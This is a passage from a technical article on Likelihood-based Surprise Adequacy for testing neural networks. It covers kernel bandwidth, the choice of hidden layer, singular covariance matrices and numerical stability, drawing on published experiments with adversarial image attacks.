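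The bandwidth affected how well LSA detected the adversarial digits and how much the results varied from network to network. Scott's and Silverman's rules both gave good detection with low variation. With Scott's rule, LSA's default, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.924, and individual networks ranged from 0.882 to 0.963. So even with a good bandwidth, a tester who trains one network could get a noticeably better or worse detector by luck.

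The two rules that did well give nearly the same bandwidth, so their success is weaker support than two independent results would be. The experiment shows that bandwidths in this range worked for one network design, one dataset and one type of attack, the fast gradient sign method. This attack changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. Weiss and colleagues caution that MNIST is small and clean and that their results may not carry over to large, noisy datasets.

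There is some reason for that caution. In the 2018 experiments, Kim and colleagues used Scott's rule on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Against the same type of attack, LSA's ROC-AUC was at least 0.93 in every MNIST layer they tried, but it ranged from 0.59 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10. The bandwidth may have nothing to do with that gap, but MNIST is an easy test of a bandwidth rule. The bandwidth experiment also measured how well LSA detected adversarial digits, and a tester looking for ordinary misclassified inputs may need a different width.

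### Widths that adapt to the data

Statisticians have long used kernels whose width varies from place to place. *Estimating a Signal In the Presence of an Unknown Background* (2011) describes Abramson's method, which first estimates the density with a fixed bandwidth and then divides that bandwidth by the square root of the estimate. Where the density is a quarter as high, the kernel is twice as wide. This smooths sparse regions without blurring dense ones, and it would suit the one-neuron examples well.

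Abramson's rule seems unlikely to work on long traces. If two traces differ by 20 points in LSA, their densities differ by a factor of e²⁰, and the rule would make one kernel about 22,000 times as wide as the other. Differences of that size are common in LSA, so a tester would have to cap the widths or use a much gentler adjustment, either of which adds a setting to tune.

Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, avoid long traces by fitting a separate one-dimensional density to every channel of the network. Each density has its own width, based on how far training activations lie from their k-th nearest neighbours. To choose k, they try seven values from 1 to 50 and keep the one that best separates the densities of ordinary held-out images from those of adversarial copies. Unlike the rules of thumb, this tunes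 the width for detection. A trained classifier then combines the channels into one score.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their method did much better than a kernel density over whole layers. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images and counted how many unusual ones got through:

| Source of unusual images | KDE per layer | KDE per channel | Normal curve per channel |
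|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 24.1% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 34.1% | 7.6% | 13.9% |
| LSUN | 28.5% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| iSUN | 33.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% |

The last column suggests that the kernel widths contributed little to the improvement. Fitting a normal curve to each channel, which requires no bandwidth, brought most of the improvement and beat the kernel densities on SVHN. On the easier CIFAR-10, a kernel density over whole layers did slightly better than a separate kernel density for each channel. Erdil and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to working in one dimension, where densities are easier to estimate.

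Another option is to do without a kernel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scores an input by the distance from its trace to the k-th nearest training trace, after scaling all traces to length 1. This resembles LSA with a very narrow kernel, but when k is above 1, a single odd training input can't by itself give nearby inputs low scores. The tester still has to choose k, but k is a count, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations.

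Work from 2026 has not settled how to choose the bandwidth for LSA. *Amortized Bandwidth Learning for Kernel Density Estimation under Logarithmic Score* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a good bandwidth from a sample, and scores the prediction by log-density, which LSA is also based on. Its training and tests use samples of 5 to 256 points, while a single MNIST class has thousands. *USAD* (2026) detects adversarial images in CIFAR-10 by comparing whole groups of images with a kernel. Varying its bandwidth 16-fold changed the share of attacks it detected by at most 0.008, compared with 0.038 for a rival method. USAD doesn't estimate densities, so this result doesn't show how robust LSA is, but a similar test would be easy to run for LSA.

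A tester can check how much the bandwidth matters on their own network with little extra computation. The Mahalanobis distances between traces don't depend on the bandwidth factor s, so the tester can compute them once and reuse them to score the inputs at half and at twice the Scott factor. If the same inputs stay at the top of the list, the bandwidth hardly matters for that network. If the lists differ, the tester can label a few dozen of the inputs that appear near the top of only one list, and keep the bandwidth whose list contains more errors.

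## Choosing the layer

LSA scores an input from the activations of one hidden layer, which the tester has to choose. The last hidden layer is commonly expected to work best. Bengio and colleagues suggested that deeper layers represent higher-level features, and Feinman and colleagues used the last hidden layer in their attack detector because they assumed it held the most helpful information. If a cat in an image moves two pixels to the left, many early-layer activations around its outline change, but a deep layer that responds to ears and whiskers should change little. Distances between deep-layer activations should therefore reflect differences in content.

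This may not hold, because training adjusts the weights only to separate the network's own classes. The deep layers can therefore lose any detail that doesn't help with that task, and an unusual input may differ from the training data in those details.

### The 2018 experiment

Kim and colleagues tested the expectation by computing LSA separately for each layer of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They altered all 10,000 test images of each dataset with five attacks:

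- FGSM is the one-step attack from the bandwidth experiment.
- BIM-A repeats small steps of the same kind and stops once the network errs.
- BIM-B takes the same steps but continues for a fixed number of them.
- JSMA changes only a few influential pixels.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

For each layer and attack, they trained a logistic classifier, which converts an LSA score into a probability that the image is adversarial. They trained it on 1,000 real and 1,000 adversarial images and evaluated it on the other 9,000 of each. They give ROC-AUC as a percentage, so 50% is guessing. The MNIST results for LSA, from the first layer to the last, were:

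| Attack | activation_1 | activation_2 | pool_1 | activation_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 93.29 |
| BIM-A | 99.94 | 99.46 | 99.73 | 81.70 |
| BIM-B | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 86.73 |
| JSMA | 98.17 | 94.42 | 99.08 | 94.45 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.48 | 99.23 | 99.61 | 37.96 |

The last hidden layer, activation_3, was the worst choice against four of the attacks and only 0.03 points better than the worst against JSMA. It did worse than random guessing against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Kim and colleagues explain that the attacked images were less surprising in this layer than real ones.

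That explanation may be wrong about the direction. A logistic classifier with a single input can only keep or reverse the order of the scores, and the result can be in the wrong direction when the two sets of scores overlap heavily. In 2023, Kim and colleagues retested the same layer with five settings for dropping low-variance neurons. One setting gave 33.64% against this attack, and the other four gave between 61% and 69%. Reversing the order turns 33.64% into 66.36%, in line with the other four, and would turn the 2018 figure into 62.04%. So the attacked images may have been slightly more surprising than real ones. In either case, the last layer barely separates attacked images from real ones, but the first layer does so almost perfectly.

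On CIFAR-10, the best layer depended on the attack. The table lists six of the eleven layers, again from first to last, with the average over the five attacks.

| Layer | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| activation_1 | 72.91 | 61.59 | 63.30 | 76.85 | 74.01 | 69.7 |
| pool_1 | 93.31 | 61.79 | 78.89 | 82.64 | 73.48 | 78.0 |
| activation_4 | 83.31 | 62.73 | 86.15 | 80.86 | 80.42 | 78.7 |
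| pool_3 | 63.46 | 51.86 | 99.77 | 67.62 | 56.21 | 67.8 |
| activation_7 | 67.96 | 61.09 | 92.18 | 83.02 | 76.85 | 76.2 |
| activation_8 | 59.28 | 52.66 | 99.60 | 73.26 | 62.15 | 69.4 |

FGSM was easiest to detect at pool_1, near the input, and BIM-B at pool_3, near the output. The last hidden layer, activation_8, was not the best against any attack. Pool_3 scored 99.77% against BIM-B, but it was the worst of all eleven layers against Carlini-Wagner and little better than guessing against BIM-A.

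The gap between BIM-A and BIM-B is striking because the two attacks differ only in when they stop. BIM-B keeps altering the image after the network has misclassified it, which probably drives the deep activations to extremes that no training image produced. The 2018 coverage figures fit this explanation. When Kim and colleagues added BIM-A images to their CIFAR-10 tests, coverage of activations outside the training range rose from 7.26% to 7.30%. Adding the same number of BIM-B images then raised it to 23.96%.

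DSA, by contrast, worked best on CIFAR-10 in the last hidden layer against BIM-B, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. Against Carlini-Wagner, it reached 94.53% in that layer, compared with 62.15% for LSA. The assumption about deep layers may therefore hold for one score but not another on the same network.

Small differences in these tables mean little, because Kim and colleagues used one trained network per dataset. In the bandwidth experiment, retraining alone moved LSA's ROC-AUC by about eight points. Many of the gaps between layers are much larger. Depth may not be the whole cause of these gaps, because the layers also differ in width, and wider layers produce longer traces, whose density is harder to estimate.

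### The 2023 extension

For the 2023 version, Kim and colleagues added a network for SVHN and a 44-layer network for CIFAR-100, and included MDSA. They trained each logistic classifier on 1% of the real and adversarial images and evaluated it on the other 99%.

The deepest layer gave the best detector in 17 of 57 cases (30%), where a case is one score on one dataset against one attack. A randomly chosen layer would have been best roughly a fifth of the time, since the smaller networks have few layers. The deepest layer therefore had a modest advantage, but the count pools LSA, DSA and MDSA, and the advantage may come largely from DSA.

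Kim and colleagues computed 736 ROC-AUC values, one for each combination of layer, score and attack they could test. Of these, 15 fell below 50% and 11 reached 100%. Results worse than guessing are therefore rare, but a tester with no labelled examples cannot detect them. Kim and colleagues concluded that every network they tested was sensitive to the choice of layer and that deeper layers offered no clear benefit.

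### Finding the best layer takes examples of the failure

To find the best layer, a tester needs labelled examples of the failure they are looking for. Examples of attacks are easy to get, because a program can generate thousands of them and the tester knows which images it altered. For ordinary mistakes, someone has to label inputs until enough mistakes turn up. The 2018 CIFAR-10 network classified 82.27% of the test images correctly, so a tester would need about 113 labels to find 20 mistakes. The MNIST network was right 99.31% of the time, so finding 20 mistakes would take about 2,900 labels. This labelling partly defeats the purpose of a score meant to save labels, unless the tester already has labelled images left over from training.

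Adversarial examples are a poor substitute for real mistakes when choosing a layer. In 2018, Kim and colleagues used activation_6 to order the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images by LSA, and the network's accuracy fell as they included images with higher LSA. But the same layer's ROC-AUC was only 51.90% against the BIM-A attack and the lowest of all eleven layers against JSMA, so a tester who chose a layer by those results would have rejected it.

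Without any examples, a middle layer looks like the safest guess. On CIFAR-10, activation_4 had the highest average over the five attacks and was close to the best layer against all but BIM-B and FGSM. This evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one small network and includes no ordinary mistakes.

Choosing a layer remains a problem in recent work on larger models. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tested LSA on 17 language models fine-tuned to classify program code, computing it from a single activation vector per input. They left out measures based on attention heads, the components that relate the words of a text to one another. Those measures would require choosing and combining layers and heads, and the choices do not carry over uniformly between model designs.

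### Why the ranking changes from layer to layer

Suppose a later layer's trace z is an invertible function of an earlier layer's trace a. No information is lost between the two layers, but the density still changes because the function stretches some regions of the activation space and squeezes others. If it stretches a small region to twice its volume, the same training traces are spread over twice the space, so the density there halves.

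The Jacobian matrix J(a) is the table of the function's partial derivatives at a, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which volume changes at that point. This gives the change-of-variables formula:

p_Z(z) = p_A(a) / |det J(a)|

Taking negative logarithms gives the effect on the surprise score:

−ln p_Z(z) = −ln p_A(a) + ln |det J(a)|

The ranking of two inputs can therefore change if the last term differs between them.

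For a linear map, z = Ma + b, the Jacobian matrix is M everywhere. Every score then shifts by the same constant, ln |det M|, and the ranking stays the same. This is also exactly true of the kernel estimate in LSA, because its bandwidth matrix H is proportional to the covariance matrix Σ. The map turns a difference u between two traces into Mu, and it turns Σ into MΣMᵀ. The squared distance becomes

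(Mu)ᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ (Mu) = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u

which is what it was before. Only the term ½ ln|H| changes, and it changes by ln |det M| for every class. The earlier example of dividing all activations by ten is a special case. A round kernel of fixed width, such as the one in Feinman and colleagues' detector, does not have this property.

A nonlinear map can reverse the ranking. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues show this in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022), using values x drawn from a standard normal distribution. One of their maps is y = tanh(x + 2). Some networks use tanh as an activation function. It flattens out towards 1 for large inputs, so it squeezes large values together. The table shows the exact surprise score for four values of x.

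| Value of x | Score of x | Score after y = 2x + 5 | Score after y = tanh(x + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.92 | 3.61 | 2.92 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.61 | −1.73 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 2.11 | −3.20 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 3.61 | −3.70 |

The linear map adds 0.69 to every score. After the tanh map, the value 2 has the lowest score of the four, although only about 2% of values are larger. Kasieczka and colleagues also trained detectors on a two-dimensional version, with ordinary points centred on 0 and unusual points centred on 1 in each dimension. Two detectors of rare points did reasonably well on the original values, but after the tanh map they tended to score the unusual points as more ordinary than the ordinary ones.

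Real networks combine linear and nonlinear steps, and most of their layers discard information. A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero outputs zero for both −0.1 and −50. A pooling layer keeps one number from each small patch of a feature map. Two inputs far apart in one layer can therefore have the same trace in the next, and no formula can recover the difference from that trace. Dropping low-variance neurons before the fit removes information too. On CIFAR-10, moving from activation_5 to activation_6 lowered LSA's ROC-AUC against FGSM from 83.80% to 63.85% and raised it against BIM-B from 96.31% to 99.74%.

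### Can any density define what is unusual?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use the change-of-variables formula to raise a general objection to detecting anomalies by density. They argue that, given unlimited data, whether an input counts as anomalous should not depend on how it is represented. A photograph of a horse is as unusual in a set of cat pictures whether the file stores colours as red, green and blue or in some other invertible code. But its density can change with the representation, even when the density is estimated perfectly.

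They show that the violation can be arbitrarily large. For any strictly positive density p and any continuous score s bounded below by a positive number, there is an invertible map after which the density at every point equals s. The map changes only the last coordinate, which it stretches by the factor p/s at each point. By the formula, the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. A suitable choice of s would therefore give the outliers the highest densities, without the map losing information about any input.

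Knowing the overall distribution doesn't help either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that leaves the distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of one ordinary point and one outlier. They add that the problem persists for learned features, even if these contain only task-relevant information. Hidden-layer activations are learned features, so low density in a deep layer doesn't guarantee that an input is unusual.

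Their example with pixels shows that rare inputs can have the same density as common ones, even without an elaborate map. About one pixel in a thousand is white in an otherwise almost black image, and a viewer would notice the white pixels at once. But the black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much colour space, so the density at white is the same as at any particular shade of black. A density threshold would therefore not flag the white pixels. LSA's offset between classes has the same cause.

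One reply is that these maps are a worst case, since Le Lan and Dinh build them to mislead and accept that people rarely design input features with that aim. Their proof shows that a bad representation can exist, but experiments are needed to find out how bad the layers of trained networks are.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that density is the best possible score when unusual inputs are spread evenly over the space. The ranking with the highest ROC-AUC orders inputs by the density of unusual inputs divided by the density of ordinary ones. An even spread makes the numerator constant, so the ranking depends only on the ordinary density. Ranking by LSA would then also be optimal if its density estimate were perfect and it used a single density for all classes.

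The condition favors the layer in which the inputs of interest are spread most evenly. The condition is hard to check without a sample of those inputs, and different kinds of unusual input may satisfy it in different layers. Adversarial examples are unlikely to satisfy it in any layer, because an attacker starts from real images and changes them as little as possible.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that the failures of likelihood-based detection are due to modeling pixels, not to likelihood itself. A density model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels assigned higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. When they trained the same kind of model on the activations just before a network's output, the densities separated the two datasets much better.

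Their larger experiment also shows how much the representation matters. They took ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and unusual ones from four other sources. They computed densities on the features of three networks trained on unlabelled images and, for comparison, scored the same features by their distance to nearby training examples.

| Network supplying the features | ROC-AUC, density | ROC-AUC, nearest neighbours |
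|---|---|---|
| MAE | 63.8% | 66.6% |
| DINO | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| DINOv2 | 93.2% | 93.1% |

MAE and DINO have the same architecture, produce vectors of the same length and were trained on the same photographs, but on different tasks. Switching between them changed the density result by 23 points, while changing the scoring method changed it by less than 3. On one of the four sources, a collection of plant and animal photographs, density on MAE's features scored 41.4%, worse than guessing. So densities can work well on learned features, as Ding and colleagues argue, but only on suitable ones. Their density model was also far more flexible than a KDE, so a better density estimator alone is unlikely to make LSA work well in a badly chosen layer.

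Another way to avoid dependence on the representation is to use the ratio of two densities. An invertible map changes both densities at a given point by the same Jacobian factor, so their ratio stays the same. Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios but point out that the second density amounts to an explicit guess about what the anomalies look like. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) adds that common methods for producing the second density often reintroduce the dependence.

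### Combining layers with SelfChecker

A tester can compare several layers instead of choosing one. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) does this with SelfChecker, a system that raises an alarm when a network's hidden layers indicate a different answer from its output. It builds on a finding by Kaya and colleagues that a network can reach the right answer in a hidden layer but still output a wrong one. In one of the SelfChecker examples, a network classified a handwritten 6 as a 1, although two of its three convolutional layers had produced features typical of a 6.

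SelfChecker fits a separate KDE for every class in every layer. It prepares the traces and sets the bandwidth as in LSA, but groups the training images by true class instead of predicted class. For a new input, it takes the class with the highest density in each layer as that layer's prediction.

This comparison depends only on the ratios between class densities. An invertible map divides every class's density at a given trace by the same determinant, so with perfect estimates the winning class would stay the same. SelfChecker can also catch some mistakes that LSA misses. If a 3 misread as an 8 has a typical trace for an 8 in one layer, LSA gives it a low score there, but its traces in other layers may still fit the 3s best. But the comparison ignores how low the densities are. An input unlike any class still gets a winning class in each layer, and SelfChecker raises no alarm if enough of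 those winners match the output.

Not every layer gives useful verdicts, so SelfChecker searches for a good set of layers for each class the network can predict. It tries every possible combination on labelled validation images and keeps the one whose alarms have the highest F1 score, which balances the share of mistakes caught against the share of alarms that are correct. An alarm goes off when at least half of the chosen layers disagree with the output. Xiao and colleagues tested the value of this search on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 10,000 test pictures of clothing, of which the network got 625 wrong:

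| Layers used | Mistakes caught | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same number as selected | 280 | 482 | 40.4% |
| All | 209 | 230 | 39.3% |
| Selected by the search | 317 | 329 | 49.9% |

Using all layers caught the fewest mistakes, so adding layers doesn't necessarily improve the detector. Selecting layers by search helped much less on the steering network Chauffeur, where the F1 score was 7.2% with selected layers and 7.0% with all of them.

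The full system adds a cross-check, in which further sets of layers propose an alternative class and can cancel or trigger an alarm. On another Fashion-MNIST network, this cut false alarms from 323 to 91, while mistakes caught fell only from 402 to 376. Across four image datasets and networks of 8 to 20 layers, the full system flagged 60.6% of wrong predictions and 2.0% of correct ones. Its average F1 score was 68.1%, compared with 59.3% for the best of three rival detectors. LSA was not among the rivals, so these results do not measure the gain over a single well-chosen layer.

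SelfChecker's exhaustive search was practical for the networks of its time, but it does not scale to much deeper ones. A network with 8 layers has 255 combinations of layers to test, one with 20 has about a million, and the 44-layer network that Kim and colleagues used for CIFAR-100 would have almost 18 trillion. A deeper network would need a shortcut, such as testing only a few layers spread through it. SelfChecker also needs many labelled validation images. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the network's answer with SelfChecker's alternative after each alarm, accuracy rose slightly on the datasets with ten classes but fell by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100, which had only 100 validation images per class. They found that the alternatives helped once there were more than 200 per class.

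## When the covariance matrix cannot be inverted

LSA's density formula needs the inverse of a class's covariance matrix, but the matrix is singular when the class has too few training traces. CIFAR-100 has few images per class, which caused problems for SelfChecker and can make LSA fail altogether. The matrix can also be singular for a class with thousands of traces if some neurons have constant or duplicate activations across those traces.

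### What the kernel divides by

The kernel uses the covariance matrix Σ twice. The inverse goes into the distance between two traces, and the determinant keeps the volume under each bump at 1. Both are easiest to follow along the principal components of the data, which are d perpendicular directions in which the traces vary without any correlation between them. The variance in each direction is called an eigenvalue of Σ, written λ₁ to λ_d. If u₁ to u_d are the parts of a difference u along these directions, and s is the Scott factor, then:

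uᵀH⁻¹u = (1/s²) · ( u₁²/λ₁ + u₂²/λ₂ + … + u_d²/λ_d )

|H| = s^(2d) · λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λ_d

If the traces do not vary in some direction, the covariance matrix has a zero eigenvalue for that direction. Computing the distance then requires dividing by zero, and the determinant is also zero. Each bump has no thickness in that direction, so all its volume lies on a flat sheet. The density is infinite on the sheet and zero everywhere else. LSA would be minus infinity for an input on the sheet and plus infinity for any other input, however close.

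A wider bandwidth doesn't help, because s² times zero is still zero.

LSA can still be computed when some eigenvalues are tiny but not zero, but the directions with those eigenvalues can dominate the score. With 5,000 traces of 128 neurons, a departure of 0.1 in a direction with a variance of 0.00001 adds about 569 points to LSA, while the same departure in a direction with a variance of 1 adds less than 0.01.

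### How a matrix becomes singular

The simplest cause is a neuron that never fires for a class. In a network that replaces negative activations with zero, a neuron that responds to closed loops might output zero for every handwritten 1. Its row and column in the covariance matrix of the 1s then contain only zeros. The neuron may still vary a lot over the whole training set because it responds to 0s and 8s, so a variance threshold catches it only if the software computes variance within each class.

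One weak response from an otherwise inactive neuron is enough to make the matrix invertible, but the neuron's variance is then so small that a similar response to a new image looks extreme. If the neuron outputs 0.2 for one of 5,000 images and zero for the rest, its variance is 0.000008. A new image that also produces 0.2 is then 71 standard deviations from the mean.

Duplicate neurons are harder to spot. If two neurons always have the same activation, the difference between them is always zero, which makes the covariance matrix singular. The same happens whenever some weighted sum of the activations is constant, and some layers guarantee this. A classifier's output probabilities always add up to 1, so their covariance matrix is singular for any dataset. Layer normalization, a step in many language models, subtracts the mean of a layer's activations from each of them, which fixes their sum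 at zero. A variance threshold does not detect any of these cases, because each neuron varies enough on its own.

The third cause is a shortage of traces. Just as two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, n traces vary in at most n − 1 directions around their mean. The covariance matrix's rank, which is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, is therefore at most n − 1. Inverting the matrix for d neurons requires at least d + 1 traces from each class. LSA fits a density to each predicted class, so the class that the network predicts least often is the first to have too few.

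Rounding can also make an invertible matrix look singular. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the smallest is 10⁻¹⁷, rounding errors in the matrix can exceed the smallest eigenvalue, which may then be computed as zero or negative.

The result depends on the version of SciPy. Older versions inverted the covariance matrix Σ directly, even if it had a slightly negative eigenvalue. Moving away from the training traces along the corresponding eigenvector would then reduce the squared distance, so a strange input could get a low score without any warning. Newer SciPy code, reproduced in the documentation of the machine-learning library DeepHyper, instead computes a Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by its transpose. The standard method for finding this factor fails unless every eigenvalue is positive, so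 the program stops with an error, which is safer than returning a wrong score.

### Too few traces on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

A number is missing from the 2023 results, apparently because there were too few traces. To save computing time, Kim and colleagues fitted the scores to random samples of the training data and checked whether the ranking of test inputs stayed the same. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, or about 500 per class, and the layer they used has 64 neurons, so the full training set provides enough traces. A 10% sample leaves only about 50 per class. With 50 traces, the covariance matrix has rank at most 49, so the traces have no variance in at least 15 of the 64 directions.

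The table gives "nan" (not a number) for LSA's rank correlation on this sample. With a 30% sample, or about 150 traces per class, LSA worked and its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the original.

MDSA needs the inverse of the same matrix, yet it produced a ranking from the 10% sample. That ranking's correlation with the original was only 0.64, compared with 0.96 for the 30% sample. Kim and colleagues do not say how they handled the inversion. They may have used a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions in which the activations vary. They conclude that 10% of the training set is enough to rank inputs much as the full set does, but on CIFAR-100 that holds for DSA, with a correlation of 0.83, and not for the two scores that use the covariance matrix.

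LSA also failed on a 10% sample of ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The sample leaves about 128 traces per class, so the matrix would be singular if 128 or more neurons remained after the variance threshold. LSA worked on a 30% sample, which leaves about 384 traces per class. A shortage of traces would explain both results, but Kim and colleagues do not report how many neurons they kept, so this is unconfirmed.

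There was probably a second problem on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues say in a footnote that they could not compute LSA there at the default threshold of 0.00001. If they mean the full training set, with about 1,281 traces per class, too few traces could be the cause only if there were more than 1,280 neurons. With 1,280 neurons or fewer, the likely causes are neurons that are silent, or almost silent, for some of the 1,000 classes.

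### A determinant too small to store

A program can also fail on a matrix that is easy to invert. Suppose 128 neurons vary independently, each with a variance of 10⁻⁵. The inverse has 10⁵ along its diagonal, but the determinant is (10⁻⁵)¹²⁸, or 10⁻⁶⁴⁰, far below the smallest positive number that double precision can hold. The computer rounds it to zero, which is the determinant of a singular matrix.

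Gundersen (2019), in *A Fast and Numerically Stable Implementation of the Multivariate Normal PDF*, explains how SciPy's function for the normal distribution avoids this. Instead of multiplying the eigenvalues, it adds up their logarithms:

ln |Σ| = ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λ_d

In the example, the sum is 128 × ln 10⁻⁵, or about −1,474, which a computer can easily store. LSA needs only half of this logarithm, so the program never has to compute the determinant itself.

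SciPy's older density estimator multiplied the covariance matrix by 2πs², took the determinant of the result and later divided by its square root. For 5,000 traces of 128 neurons, that determinant rounds to zero if the geometric mean of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues is below about 0.0005. If the mean is above about 46, the determinant exceeds the largest number that double precision can hold. In either case, every score in the class is infinite or undefined. Rescaling a layer's activations can be enough to cause this.

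This may explain some of the errors that users of the original program ran into. Kim and colleagues' instructions for their code advise raising the variance threshold if the program reports "NaN, infinity or a value too large". Raising it can help even when the dropped neurons did no harm, because a determinant that is the product of 70 small numbers is less likely to round to zero than one that is the product of 128. With 70 neurons, the typical eigenvalue can fall to about 0.000005 before the determinant rounds to zero. A newer version of the library solves the problem without dropping neurons, by using logarithms. This does not help with a truly singular matrix, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

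### The threshold experiment

For the 2023 version, Kim and colleagues tested how the variance threshold affects the detection of adversarial images. They tried five thresholds and no threshold. The table shows how many neurons remained in the chosen layer of each network.

| Threshold | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0 | 127 | 64 |
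| 0.001 | 70 | 71 | 128 | 64 |
| 0.0001 | 111 | 126 | 128 | 64 |
| 0.00001 | 120 | 127 | 128 | 64 |
| None | 128 | 128 | 128 | 64 |

Variance depends on the scale of the activations, so multiplying a layer's activations by ten raises every variance a hundredfold. A variance threshold that suits one network may therefore be useless on another. For example, a threshold of 0.01 removes every neuron on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100.

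LSA worked without any threshold on all four networks. On MNIST, eight neurons had variances below 0.00001, but the fit still went through, so they were probably not completely silent for any class. The ROC-AUC values for LSA on MNIST, as percentages, were:

| Threshold | Neurons kept | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 83.78 | 57.15 | 73.41 | 76.54 | 61.47 |
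| 0.001 | 70 | 91.57 | 80.49 | 90.59 | 95.97 | 61.64 |
| 0.0001 | 111 | 90.13 | 78.48 | 86.21 | 95.78 | 64.45 |
| 0.00001 | 120 | 90.15 | 78.30 | 85.93 | 95.77 | 33.64 |
| None | 128 | 89.86 | 78.89 | 85.43 | 95.74 | 68.88 |

Dropping eight nearly constant neurons lowered the result for the Carlini-Wagner attack from 68.88% to 33.64%. This drop is mostly the reversal described in the section on layers, and the scores separate the images about equally well in both cases. If Kim and colleagues again trained each classifier on only 1% of the images, the direction may be due to chance. For the other four attacks, removing the same neurons changed the result by less than 0.6 points.

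Keeping only four neurons reduced performance much more, although LSA still reached 83.78% against FGSM. Very few neurons apparently contained most of the useful information about that attack.

Across LSA, DSA and MDSA, a threshold of 0.001 gave the highest ROC-AUC most often, in 18 cases, compared with 6 for 0.0001 and 5 each for 0.00001 and no threshold. For LSA alone, it was best in 7 of the 10 comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though most of those gains were small. The only gains of more than two points over no threshold were about 5 points against BIM-B on MNIST and 10 points against FGSM on CIFAR-10. Against Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, the same threshold lowered ROC-AUC by 7 points.

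A threshold of 0.001 dropped almost half the neurons in these two networks, so a tester might get a similar effect in other networks by keeping the more variable half. That is a guess from two small networks, and Kim and colleagues tuned the threshold on adversarial images, not on ordinary mistakes.

### What each repair distorts

A variance threshold can discard the evidence a tester is looking for. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for all 5,000 training images that the network classified as 3s, but outputs 4 for a new image also classified as a 3. LSA ignores this unusual output because the threshold removes the neuron before the fit. A tester can keep the information by separately flagging inputs that activate a neuron that is normally inactive for their predicted class.

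Weiss and Tonella offer the option of keeping only a fixed number of the most variable neurons, which deals directly with a shortage of traces. With 50 traces per class, for example, the tester must keep fewer than 50 neurons. But this selection favours neurons with large activations over neurons with informative ones. It also doesn't remove duplicates, because two identical neurons have the same variance, so the tester usually keeps or drops both.

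Weiss and Tonella also add a small constant ε to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. This raises every eigenvalue by ε, so directions with zero variance get a variance of ε. Their program sets ε automatically and is designed to keep it small enough that the scores change little. In the directions that had zero variance, however, the score depends almost entirely on ε.

Suppose two duplicate neurons both gave the activations 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 on five training inputs. The table shows LSA for three new inputs after adding different constants.

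| ε | Both neurons at 1.5 | Both neurons at 3.0 | One at 1.6, the other at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.2 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | −3.6 | 9.8 | 167 |
| 0.000001 | −5.9 | 7.5 | 17,094 |

With the largest constant, the input at 3.0 is the most surprising, and the difference between the two neurons' activations barely matters. With the smaller constants, that difference outweighs everything else. We cannot tell from the training data which ranking is right, because the two activations never differed in training. If the neurons are duplicates by design, their activations will not differ on new inputs either, and the constant only shifts all scores equally. But if the training sample was too small to include a case where they differ, an ordinary new input could get an enormous score.

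The constant ε also affects comparisons between classes. Each flat direction adds ½ ln ε to every score in its class, which is −9.2 for ε = 10⁻⁸. A class with ten flat directions therefore has scores 92 points lower than if those directions had a variance of 1. In a single ranking of all inputs, ordinary members of that class could rank far below those of other classes.

Shrinkage is a more systematic version of the same idea. It replaces Σ with a mixture of Σ and a round matrix that has the average variance v in every direction:

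Σ_new = (1 − α) · Σ + α · v · I

Here I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a flat direction gets a tenth of the average variance. Because v changes with the scale of the activations, the tester doesn't have to retune α if the layer is rescaled. Statisticians also have formulas for estimating a good α from the data. As α increases, the kernel loses the shape of the data, and at α = 1 it is completely round. Shrinkage also treats all flat directions alike. In the 10% sample of CIFAR-100, at least 15 directions would get the same variance, even though the network's activations may vary much more in some of them than in others.

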